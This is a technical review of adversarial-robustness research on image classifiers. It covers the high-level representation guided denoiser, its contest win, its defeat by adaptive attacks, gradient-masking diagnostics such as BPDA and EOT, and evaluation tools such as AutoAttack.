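Liao and colleagues found that a denoiser trained to reproduce clean pixels gave little protection on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On images attacked at a budget of 4/255, it raised the accuracy of their classifier, Inception v3, only from 14.5% to 20.0%. At 16/255, it slightly reduced accuracy, from 14.4% to 13.8%. These attacks were oblivious, the easiest kind to defend against.

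Better pixel matching did not help. Of the two denoising networks they compared, the one with much the lower pixel error gave significantly worse accuracy under these attacks. To find out why, they measured how far each layer's response to a perturbed image $x_p$ was from its response to the clean image $x$:

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

The denoiser removed much of the perturbation from the pixels, but the remaining relative error, averaged over 30 images, grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was close to the error for images that had not been denoised. Gaussian noise led to a much smaller error at that layer.

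Liao and colleagues called this the error amplification effect. For example, if the relative error grew by 25% at every layer, an initial error of 1% would reach 87% after 20 layers. A pixel loss does little to prevent this because it gives the same weight to all errors of the same size. It penalises a faint residue of the attack no more than an equally faint blur, even if the residue lies in a direction to which the classifier is very sensitive and the blur would have little effect on it.

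### The guided denoiser

Their solution was to judge the denoiser by its effect on the classifier. They called the result a high-level representation guided denoiser.

The denoising network is a U-net. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes the whole image through a narrow middle layer, which may lose fine detail. A U-net adds direct connections from each layer of the encoder to the decoder layer with the same resolution. Liao and colleagues also had the network predict only the perturbation, which is easier than rebuilding the whole photograph. If $x^*$ is the attacked image and $D_w$ is the U-net with weights $w$, the cleaned image is

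$$\hat{x} = x^* - D_w(x^*)$$

Liao and colleagues used the loss from the background section, $L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$, which sums the absolute differences at layer $l$. They tried setting $l$ to the topmost convolutional layer, which gives high-level features, and to the logits. In a third version, they replaced this loss with the classifier's ordinary classification loss on the correct label, again training only the denoiser.

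The training set contained 210,000 adversarial images made from 30,000 clean ones with FGSM and its iterative form. Training took fewer than 30 passes through these images.

### The classifier as teacher

The version with the loss on the logits closely resembles high-temperature distillation, although Liao and colleagues do not call it that. The teacher is the classifier applied to the clean image. The student is the denoiser followed by the same classifier, applied to the attacked image and trained to match the teacher's logits. Unlike in Hinton and colleagues' method, the student starts with the teacher's weights, and training changes only the denoiser. This training needs no correct labels, but a perfect student would also copy the teacher's mistakes, so the classifier's accuracy on clean images, 76.7%, is roughly the best result to expect from it.

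The gradient that trains the denoiser is also informative about its security. For the version with logits $z_i$, it is

$$\nabla_w L = -\sum_i \operatorname{sign}\big(z_i(\hat{x}) - z_i(x)\big)\, \left(\frac{\partial D_w(x^*)}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}}\, z_i(\hat{x})$$

Training the denoiser requires sending a useful gradient back through the classifier and into the denoising network. This calculation includes the gradient of a logit with respect to the image, which an attacker also uses. The attacker only has to continue the same calculation back to the input.

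The version trained on correct labels did about as well as the other two, even though it has no teacher. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from sending the loss through the classifier, and that the extra information in the teacher's outputs matters less.

### Results without an adaptive attacker

Liao and colleagues compared their denoisers with the method from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against several networks. The table gives the accuracy of each defence. The "oblivious" columns show results from the tests that Liao and colleagues labelled white-box, and the "black-box" columns show results from tests where the attacker used other networks.

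| Defence | Clean | Oblivious, 4/255 | Oblivious, 16/255 | Black-box, 4/255 | Black-box, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Denoiser, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
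| Denoiser, label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

The logit version lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point and almost cancelled the effect of the weaker attacks. It also needed less training than ensemble adversarial training, which had made about 200 passes over all 1.2 million ImageNet training images.

The denoiser also worked for a classifier it had not been trained with. Liao and colleagues put the denoiser guided by Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. Under the oblivious attacks at 16/255, it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser guided by the ResNet itself. They also trained a denoiser on 750 of the ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy at 16/255 rose from 15.3% to 65.7%, so the denoiser had learned something about the attacks that did not depend on the particular objects pictured.

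The guided denoiser, trained with the logit loss, produced images that were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images had been, so it had not really learned to denoise. Liao and colleagues plotted the change each denoiser made against the perturbation it was supposed to remove, and fitted a straight line. With the pixel loss the slope was below 1, so the denoiser removed only part of the perturbation. With the logit loss the slope was above 1, and the points were widely scattered. They concluded that the guided denoiser reduces the adversarial noise but also adds a perturbation of its own that helps the classifier.

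This fits the loss, which penalises only wrong logits, whatever the image looks like. It also means that the denoiser works much as an attacker does, by making small changes that have a large effect on the classifier. Its success is therefore poor evidence that it returns images to the surface on which natural images lie.

### The NIPS 2017 contest

Google Brain organised a contest in 2017 in which teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran them against each other. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks. The organisers used 5,000 secret images and let attacks change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. Attackers could not inspect or query the defences.

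Liao and colleagues' team came first with an entry that averaged the logits of four classifiers, each preceded by its own denoiser trained with the feature loss. It scored 95.3%, against 92.4% for the runner-up, and ran faster than any of the next four entries. The score is higher than the accuracy figures in the table above, probably because the organisers labelled the new photographs with an existing classifier and then checked the labels by hand, which favours images that are easy for classifiers.

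Kurakin and colleagues also computed each defence's accuracy against the single attack that reduced it most. The winner's accuracy fell to 11.8%, far below its average. The best worst-case result, 53.6%, came from the entry in 24th place. An attacker with no access to the winning defence had therefore already found a way to defeat it on most images.

The organisers' baseline defence shows how much secrecy can matter. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that this network scored 95.3% in the first development round and finished ahead of 69 other submissions. Its developers then released it, so contestants could compute gradients on it directly. In the final round it scored 77.3% and came 56th. Some of the fall may be due to general improvements in the attacks, since teams kept refining their entries between rounds.

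### Attacking through the denoiser

In February 2018, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues reproduced the guided denoiser in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* and confirmed that it had 75% accuracy against an oblivious attack at 2/255. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%. They noted that Gu and Rigazio had found something similar on MNIST.

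Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the attack on the code and trained networks that Liao and colleagues had released. Unmodified PGD with a budget of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0%. When they chose a wrong class at random for each image, the attack produced that class every time.

The calculation takes one application of the chain rule. Write the denoiser as $g(x) = x - D_w(x)$ and let $J_D$ be the matrix of derivatives of the U-net's output with respect to its input. The adaptive attacker follows

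$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = \big(I - J_D(x)\big)^{\!\top}\; \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

An oblivious attacker leaves out the first factor and computes the second at the image $x$ instead of the cleaned image $g(x)$. Standard software computes the full expression automatically for any differentiable network.

A linear example shows how a defence can resist an oblivious attack perfectly while its gradient remains available. Take the classifier with $n = 3{,}072$ inputs from the background section, and suppose that half of its weights have magnitude 0.01 and half 0.03, so that the average $m$ is still 0.02. Let $s$ be the vector of the weights' signs. The oblivious attacker moves the image by $-\epsilon s$. Suppose a denoiser has learned to remove exactly this pattern:

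$$g(x) = x - \frac{s \cdot x}{n}\, s$$

The oblivious attack now has no effect at any budget. But the complete system is still a linear classifier, with weights $w' = w - ms$, each of magnitude 0.01. An attacker who follows the signs of these weights at a budget of 16/255 changes the score by $0.0627 \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072 \approx 1.93$. If the correct class led by 1.5 after denoising, it now trails by 0.43. The denoiser in this example at least halves the effect of the best attack, whereas Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders strengthened it.

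A purifier can even enlarge an adversarial perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked APE-GAN, a similar defence whose purifier is a generative network. Their adversarial examples were at an average distance of 4.3 from the original images before APE-GAN cleaned them and 5.8 afterwards. Faint lines from the attack also became more pronounced.

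### An oblivious test is not a masked gradient

Neither defensive distillation nor the guided denoiser was robust, though each appeared to be for a different reason. Distillation made the gradient round to zero, so Carlini and Wagner had to change the attack to break it. The guided denoiser is differentiable and deterministic and did not hide the gradient, so PGD run directly on the denoiser and classifier together succeeded immediately. The denoiser had looked robust because its designers had tested it only with attacks computed without it.

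The other defence Athalye and Carlini examined, Pixel Deflection, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones. This operation has no useful gradient, so they needed BPDA, a technique for getting around such steps, to break the defence. They broke the guided denoiser without any such technique.

Uesato and colleagues have a definition that covers both cases. They call a model's obscurity to an attack the difference between its true adversarial risk and the risk that the attack measures:

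$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, a) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, a)$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the expected loss under the worst perturbation within the budget and $\hat{L}(\theta, a)$ is the expected loss under the attack $a$. Obscurity depends on the attack as well as the model. In terms of accuracy, the guided denoiser had an obscurity of 75 percentage points to the oblivious attack and none to PGD on the complete system.

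In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) list denoising with autoencoders among the defences that can cause shattered, vanishing or exploding gradients. Some autoencoder denoisers do, but gradient problems do not explain why the guided denoiser failed. Three of them had worked on the guided denoiser, and by 2019 their definition of a white-box attack had changed to one in which the attacker has access to the defence and designs adaptive attacks against it. They did not include the guided denoiser among the 16 models they tested, of which the most robust were adversarially trained.

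### Does the black-box result still count?

Some evidence supports Liao and colleagues' view that black-box attacks matter more in practice. Uesato and colleagues, who reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%, still credit it with real progress against black-box attacks. Kurakin and colleagues likewise write that denoising fails when the attacker knows about it but can be effective when the attacker does not.

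The guided denoiser has remained relevant as newer transfer attacks have appeared. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports that two established attacks, computed on a single Inception v3 network, fooled it 6.9% and 16.9% of the time, compared with averages of 13.0% and 17.0% across seven defences. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) still uses it as one of five standard defences for testing new attacks.

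In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) make a stronger version of the general argument. Their co-author David Wagner had earlier worked with Carlini on breaking defences. The group calls the white-box threat model unrealistic and says that defenders should worry most about attackers who download a public model, attack it and hope that the result transfers. These attackers cannot train their own networks or send many queries to the target. As a defence, the group proposes training the classifier on transfer attacks from a few public models chosen to differ from one another.

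Their case is more convincing than the one for the guided denoiser because of how they measure success. They consider 24 public models and 11 attack methods, assume that the attacker knows the defence, and report accuracy against the most damaging combination. On ImageNet this was 62%, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network, and clean accuracy was only about two points below that of an undefended model. Judged by its worst case, the guided denoiser's result in the contest would be 11.8% instead of 95.3%. The 62% and 11.8% are not directly comparable, because the contest included attacks that its participants had built for the purpose and allowed perturbations of up to 16/255. Worst-case accuracy is still useful to a defender who cares about black-box attacks.

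Athalye and Carlini object to the oblivious threat model. Carlini and Wagner had defined it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* as an extremely weak test to show that some defences fail even that, and they never meant passing it to count as an achievement. A serious attacker will consider that there may be a defence. Even in a black-box attack, the attacker may know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters.

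MagNet uses autoencoders to detect suspicious images and to clean the rest. Its designers claimed it was secure against attackers who did not know the autoencoders' weights. Carlini and Wagner attacked it without those weights by training 32 autoencoders of their own and looking for small perturbations that worked against all of them together. These perturbations fooled the defender's autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. They were 37% and 50% larger, respectively, than those needed without MagNet, but still small. Carlini and Wagner advise anyone who claims black-box security to test it with attacks computed on a copy of the defence.

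Neither Athalye and Carlini nor Uesato and colleagues tried this on the guided denoiser, so its resistance to such an attack is uncertain, but there are reasons to doubt it. A denoiser guided by one classifier worked almost as well for another, which suggests that separately trained denoisers learn similar corrections and might share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarial examples computed through one purifier, at a budget of 4/255, transfer to a range of others, including some that work quite differently. If someone deploys the denoiser that Liao and colleagues released, attackers also have access to its exact weights.

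The argument from practicality continued after the defeat. In *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (December 2018) tested a denoising autoencoder on MNIST only against attackers who did not know about it, leaving out white-box attacks as "highly unlikely". They also wrote that Gu and Rigazio had not explored denoising autoencoders against adversarial attacks, but Gu and Rigazio had done so and reported that the combined network was easier to attack.

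Their results show that even an oblivious test can depend heavily on the attacker's choice of architecture. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.5, the autoencoder raised accuracy under FGSM from 13.76% to 95.55% when the attacker used a network with the same architecture as the defender's. When the attacker used a different architecture, accuracy with the autoencoder was only 78.37%. Sahay and colleagues call this second attacker less informed, so the defence should have done better against it. It probably did worse because they had trained the autoencoder on attacks against the first architecture, and it had become specialised in removing them.

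### Training the denoiser and classifier together

Gu and Rigazio had recommended training the complete system, and Liao and colleagues mentioned doing so as future work, with new attacks generated during training. In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) moved towards this by placing small denoising autoencoders between the layers of a classifier and training everything jointly, on clean images and on adversarial examples made against the network as it learned. They reasoned that a network's hidden responses have a simpler structure than raw images, which should make unusual responses easier to recognise and correct.

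Lamb and colleagues compared autoencoders in the hidden layers with a setup closer to the guided denoiser, in which the autoencoder cleans the image but the loss applies to the hidden responses. On CIFAR-10, under FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.03, adversarial training alone gave 79.34% accuracy. Adding an autoencoder at the input raised this to 79.77%, and adding autoencoders in the hidden layers raised it to 81.80%. Almost all of the robustness in this test came from adversarial training, and Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that they had seen improvements only when they combined their method with it.

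Even these figures may be too high. The networks were trained and tested on the same attack, FGSM, and such training can leave a network with no robustness to PGD. When Lamb and colleagues increased the budget to 0.3 for both training and testing, their network still had 80.47% accuracy. That budget lets an attacker change every pixel value by 30% of its full range, so the high accuracy is probably due more to the weakness of FGSM than to the robustness of the network. Under PGD, the gains over adversarial training were 1.1 percentage points on MNIST and 1.6 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing.

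Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running PGD on Fashion-MNIST networks with increasingly large budgets. The attack eventually succeeded, as it should if the gradients are useful. But those networks had been trained on PGD examples, so the check does not settle whether the CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM examples mask their gradients. Kurakin and colleagues warn that adversarial training often leads a network to do so.

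## Gradient masking and how to test for it, 2018 to 2020

In February 2018, Athalye and colleagues published ways to detect gradient masking and to attack defences that rely on it. They studied nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed, without proof, that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets that the inventors had set. The other two defences, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it, performed as well as claimed.

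### How a defence loses its gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused directly by a defence's design, as opposed to masking that a network learns in training. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because some step of the defence has no useful derivative or because of numerical errors. Many simple denoisers shatter gradients. JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels both involve rounding, which has a derivative of zero almost everywhere because a slight change in the input usually leaves the output the same. The saturated softmax of a distilled student also fits the definition because its zeros come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

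Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices for each input, so the gradient changes from run to run. One ICLR denoiser, for example, dropped random pixels and filled the gaps with a smoothing procedure. An attacker who follows the gradient of a single run targets a version of the defence that will not occur again.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row. PixelDefend, for example, rewrites an image one pixel at a time to make it more probable according to a generative network. The gradient of this process is a product with one factor for each step. If every step shrinks the gradient by 10%, then after 1,000 steps it is about $10^{-46}$ of its original size, which is smaller than any positive 32-bit floating-point number. If every step enlarges it by 10%, it becomes too large for a 32-bit number.

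### BPDA and EOT

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence to compute its output, but substitutes a smooth function for the troublesome step when computing the gradient. A denoiser $D$ returns an image close to its input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = D(x)}$$

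The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses it to change the uncleaned one. This takes hardly more work than an oblivious attack. The attacker must still use the real denoiser when computing the output. Replacing PixelDefend with the identity in both the forward and backward passes made the attack completely ineffective. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step follows a slightly inaccurate gradient.

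For random defences, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT). If $t$ is the random transformation that the defence applies, the attacker follows the average gradient over $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x)), y\big)$$

Suppose the average gradient for some pixel is 1, and the random choices add roughly normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. The gradient from a single draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, little better than guessing. Averaging 40 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.79 and gives the correct sign 90% of the time.

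These two techniques broke most of the ICLR defences. The table compares the accuracy the inventors measured under their own attacks with the accuracy under the new attacks. The first defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones.

| Defence | Dataset | Original test | New attack | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
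| Random pixel removal and repair | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

The PixelDefend paper had ruled out an attack on the whole system because the system's gradients vanish and take too much computation. BPDA avoids both problems by never computing those gradients. The paper that introduced random resizing had likewise called a stronger attack that covers many random choices computationally impossible.

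Athalye and colleagues had partial success against Defense-GAN, a purifier that searches for the closest image that a generative network $G$ can produce. They searched for an input $z$ such that $G(z)$ is close to the original image but the classifier gets it wrong. A perfect purifier would return $G(z)$ unchanged, since the generator can already produce it, so in theory the defence has no robustness. In practice, Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and changes the image, which undoes some of the attacks. A second attack, which used BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

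### When both defences mask the gradient

A denoiser in front of a distilled classifier can mask the gradient twice. Let $z$ be the classifier's logits, $q$ its probabilities, and $e_y$ a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Writing $u = D(x)$ for the cleaned image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the original image is

$$\nabla_x L = J_D(x)^{\!\top}\; J_z(u)^{\!\top}\, \big(q(u) - e_y\big)$$

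where $J_D$ and $J_z$ are the matrices of derivatives of the denoiser and of the logits. Saturation makes $q - e_y$ zero, and a denoiser that rounds its input makes $J_D$ zero. Either is enough to make the whole product zero. Neither affects $J_z$, which contains the information the attacker needs.

An image with one pixel is enough to see how this works. Let the pixel value be $x = 0.58$, and let the attacker change it by at most 0.15. The denoiser rounds to one decimal place, and the classifier gives class 1, the correct class, a probability of

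$$f(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1000(u - 0.5)}}$$

The denoiser returns 0.6, the logit is $1000 \times 0.1 = 100$, and the probability rounds to exactly 1. The attacker can try to repair the loss, by using the logit instead of the cross-entropy, or the denoiser's derivative, by using BPDA with the identity:

| Loss | Derivative used for the denoiser | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | true value, 0 | 0 |
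| Cross-entropy | identity, 1 | 0 after rounding |
| Logit | true value, 0 | 0 |
| Logit | identity, 1 | 1,000 |

With both repairs, the gradient correctly indicates that lowering $x$ lowers the logit. Two steps of 0.07 take the pixel from 0.58 to 0.51 and then to 0.44. At 0.51, the denoiser returns 0.5 and the classifier gives the two classes equal probability. At 0.44, the denoiser returns 0.4, the logit is −100, and the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of almost 1. The total change is 0.14, which is within the budget.

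An attacker who tries each repair separately gets a zero gradient both times and may conclude that the system is robust, so masking is harder to diagnose in a combined defence than in either of its parts. Once the attacker applies both repairs, however, combining the defences adds no further resistance. The attacker can then follow the gradient $J_z(u)^{\top}(e_i - e_y)$, where $i$ is the strongest wrong class and $y$ is the correct class.

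Rounding changes how far the attacker has to go, but it moves the adversarial examples without removing them. Without the denoiser, the class boundary is at 0.5, which is 0.08 away from this image. If ties count as class 1, the denoiser moves the boundary to 0.45, so the attacker needs a change of about 0.13. But a class 0 image with a pixel value of 0.40 is then 0.05 from the boundary instead of 0.10.

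However, the identity is a good approximation only for a denoiser that changes the image little, so a purifier that redraws the image may need a better one.

### What ensembles of weak defences cost the attacker

Even without masking, a combination might help if each part blocked attacks that the other missed. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on three combinations. One used simple denoisers, but none included distillation. For each combination, they looked for the smallest perturbation, by Euclidean length, that would defeat the whole system.

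Feature squeezing uses denoising to make two cleaned copies of each image, one with fewer brightness levels and one smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The classifier labels the original and both copies, and the system rejects the image if the predicted class probabilities differ too much. Reducing the brightness levels was meant to remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing was meant to remove large changes to a few.

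Another combination, specialists+1, has one classifier for all the classes and a set of specialists that each cover only some of them. The system treats an image as suspicious if these classifiers disagree on it. For the third combination, He and colleagues joined three detectors of adversarial examples that other researchers had designed independently, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it.

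The attacks succeeded on every image against feature squeezing and specialists+1, and the joined detectors failed too. The average perturbations were:

| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
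| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

On MNIST, attackers needed 23.3% more perturbation when smoothing was added to the reduction in brightness levels. Fooling specialists+1 took 81.2% more perturbation than fooling an ordinary classifier, and fooling the three detectors took about 60% more. The figure for specialists+1 is probably too high, because He and colleagues made the ensemble output a randomly chosen wrong class, while the attack on the ordinary classifier seems to have accepted any wrong class, which is easier.

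In the CIFAR-10 results for feature squeezing, the attack on the combined defence needed an average perturbation of 0.601, while the attack on the reduction in brightness levels alone needed 0.945. An image that passes the combined check must get nearly the same probabilities with and without the reduction, so it should almost always fool the classifier after the reduction alone. The smallest perturbation that defeats the reduction alone can therefore hardly be larger than 0.601 on average. The attack on the reduction was probably poor. He et al. had run it on a network without the rounding step and checked whether any of the intermediate images also fooled the network with rounding. Like every distance that an attack finds, 0.945 is only an upper limit on the distance an attacker needs.

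He et al. suggest that the detectors added so little because the same adversarial examples fool several of them. Their data only partly support this. Examples made to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third more than 90% of the time, but examples made to evade the third evaded the others only about 20% of the time.

Some later defenders tried to make their defences unpredictable to an informed attacker. In *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021) pass the output of a denoising autoencoder through a second autoencoder that compresses it, and train the classifier on compressed images. They acknowledge that each of their defences fails alone against an adaptive white-box attack. They therefore choose a defence at random from a collection for each input, because an attack designed for one works much less well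 against another. But an attacker who knows the collection can treat the choice as one more random transformation and average over it with EOT. The protection then depends on how much the defences differ, and He and colleagues' results suggest that they may differ little.

### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five results that could not occur if the attack were working properly, so any of them should make a tester suspect masking.

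One sign of gradient masking is that a single-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one such as PGD. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. The comparison fails when the gradient is exactly zero, because neither attack moves the image and both look equally weak. A badly chosen step size can also make PGD do worse on a network without gradient masking.

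A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy in its inventors' white-box test, but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another network. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, its accuracy was 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. However, transfer attacks often fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy. This sign also would not have exposed the guided denoiser, which did about as well against black-box attacks as against oblivious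 ones.

With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with something else. Tramèr and colleagues found that a defence based on error-correcting codes still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same grey. The paper introducing the defence had presented its accuracy curve as evidence against masking, since accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew. The remaining accuracy was caused by a numerically unstable series of exponentials and logarithms at the end of the network. Removing it and using a loss on the logits reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to less than 5%. A defence passes this test if its accuracy falls to zero at enormous budgets, but the same attack can still miss most of the adversarial examples at 8/255.

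A larger perturbation budget should noticeably increase an attack's success. If it doesn't, the defence may be masking gradients. Another sign of masking is that trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. This sign can mislead. Random perturbations reduced the accuracy of one randomised MNIST defence below 50%, but Tramèr and colleagues traced this to the defence's instability. It misclassified even clean images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it made a mistake.

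By 2022, researchers commonly treated a defence that showed none of the five signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had warned of this themselves. The absence of signs is therefore weak evidence of robustness, though the presence of one is still a good reason to look for a better attack.

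### AutoAttack

Many poor evaluations came from badly tuned attacks, and Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tried to remove the need for tuning. They introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

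- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps have increased the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss on the logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
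- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, before the adjustment for a chosen wrong class, it is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{a - b}$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit, $w$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $a$ and $b$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. If they are 50, −50 and −100 and the first class is correct, the loss is $-100/150 = -0.67$. Dividing them all by a temperature of 20 gives 2.5, −2.5 and −5, and the loss is still −0.67. This makes the attack immune to the saturation that protected defensive distillation, without the attacker having to know about it.

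The choice of loss can make a large difference. On one CIFAR-10 network with a reported accuracy of 31.4%, accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under Auto-PGD with the new loss.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 deterministic networks. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. Croce and Hein also tested nine networks with randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT. Accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven. The most robust networks on CIFAR-10 all used some form of adversarial training.

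Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, without claiming it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, also allows for stronger attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists the accuracy of more than 120 defences under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate, which may come from another attack.

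### Thirteen defences and what a fixed test misses

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no fixed set of attacks would be enough to test a defence. They re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks, which had been rare three years earlier, but Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence with existing techniques. The original tests had missed these weaknesses because the inventors' attacks optimised the wrong objective, stopped too early or had been designed for a different defence.

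K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen, shows particularly clearly how much a fixed test and an adaptive one can differ. It keeps the largest responses in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which its inventors intended to make gradients useless. Even a tiny change to the image can change which responses are kept, and the output then jumps. AutoAttack, the fixed test, reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues used an adaptive attack that smooths out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The inventors had reported 50.0% for the network that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, so the two tests may have used slightly different networks, but that would hardly explain so large a difference.

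Standard attacks also do not try to evade detectors. A defence called *The Odds Are Odd* adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change suspiciously. PGD tends to produce images about which the classifier is far too confident, and Carlini and Wagner's attack produces images very close to the boundary between classes, so the defence can catch both. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and looked for a perturbation that would give the attacked image the same logits:

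$$\min_{x'} \; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The attack used expectation over transformation (EOT) to account for the noise. It fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected none of the adversarial examples, although its inventors had claimed a 71.4% detection rate.

The defence among the thirteen that most resembles a trained combination of denoiser and classifier is ME-Net. It deletes a large random share of the pixels, reconstructs the image from those that remain, and trains the classifier on the reconstructions. Its inventors attacked it with BPDA but did not average over the random deletions. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced their results and then added EOT with 40 draws per step. Both tests used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

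| Network | BPDA | BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same architecture had more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so the denoiser made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because the attack used in training was too weak. If the denoiser stops the training attack from finding the worst perturbations, the classifier never learns to resist them. Thermometer encoding had weakened adversarial training in the same way. This is a serious problem for anyone who combines a denoiser with adversarial training, because a masked gradient weakens the attacks used in training as well as those used in testing.

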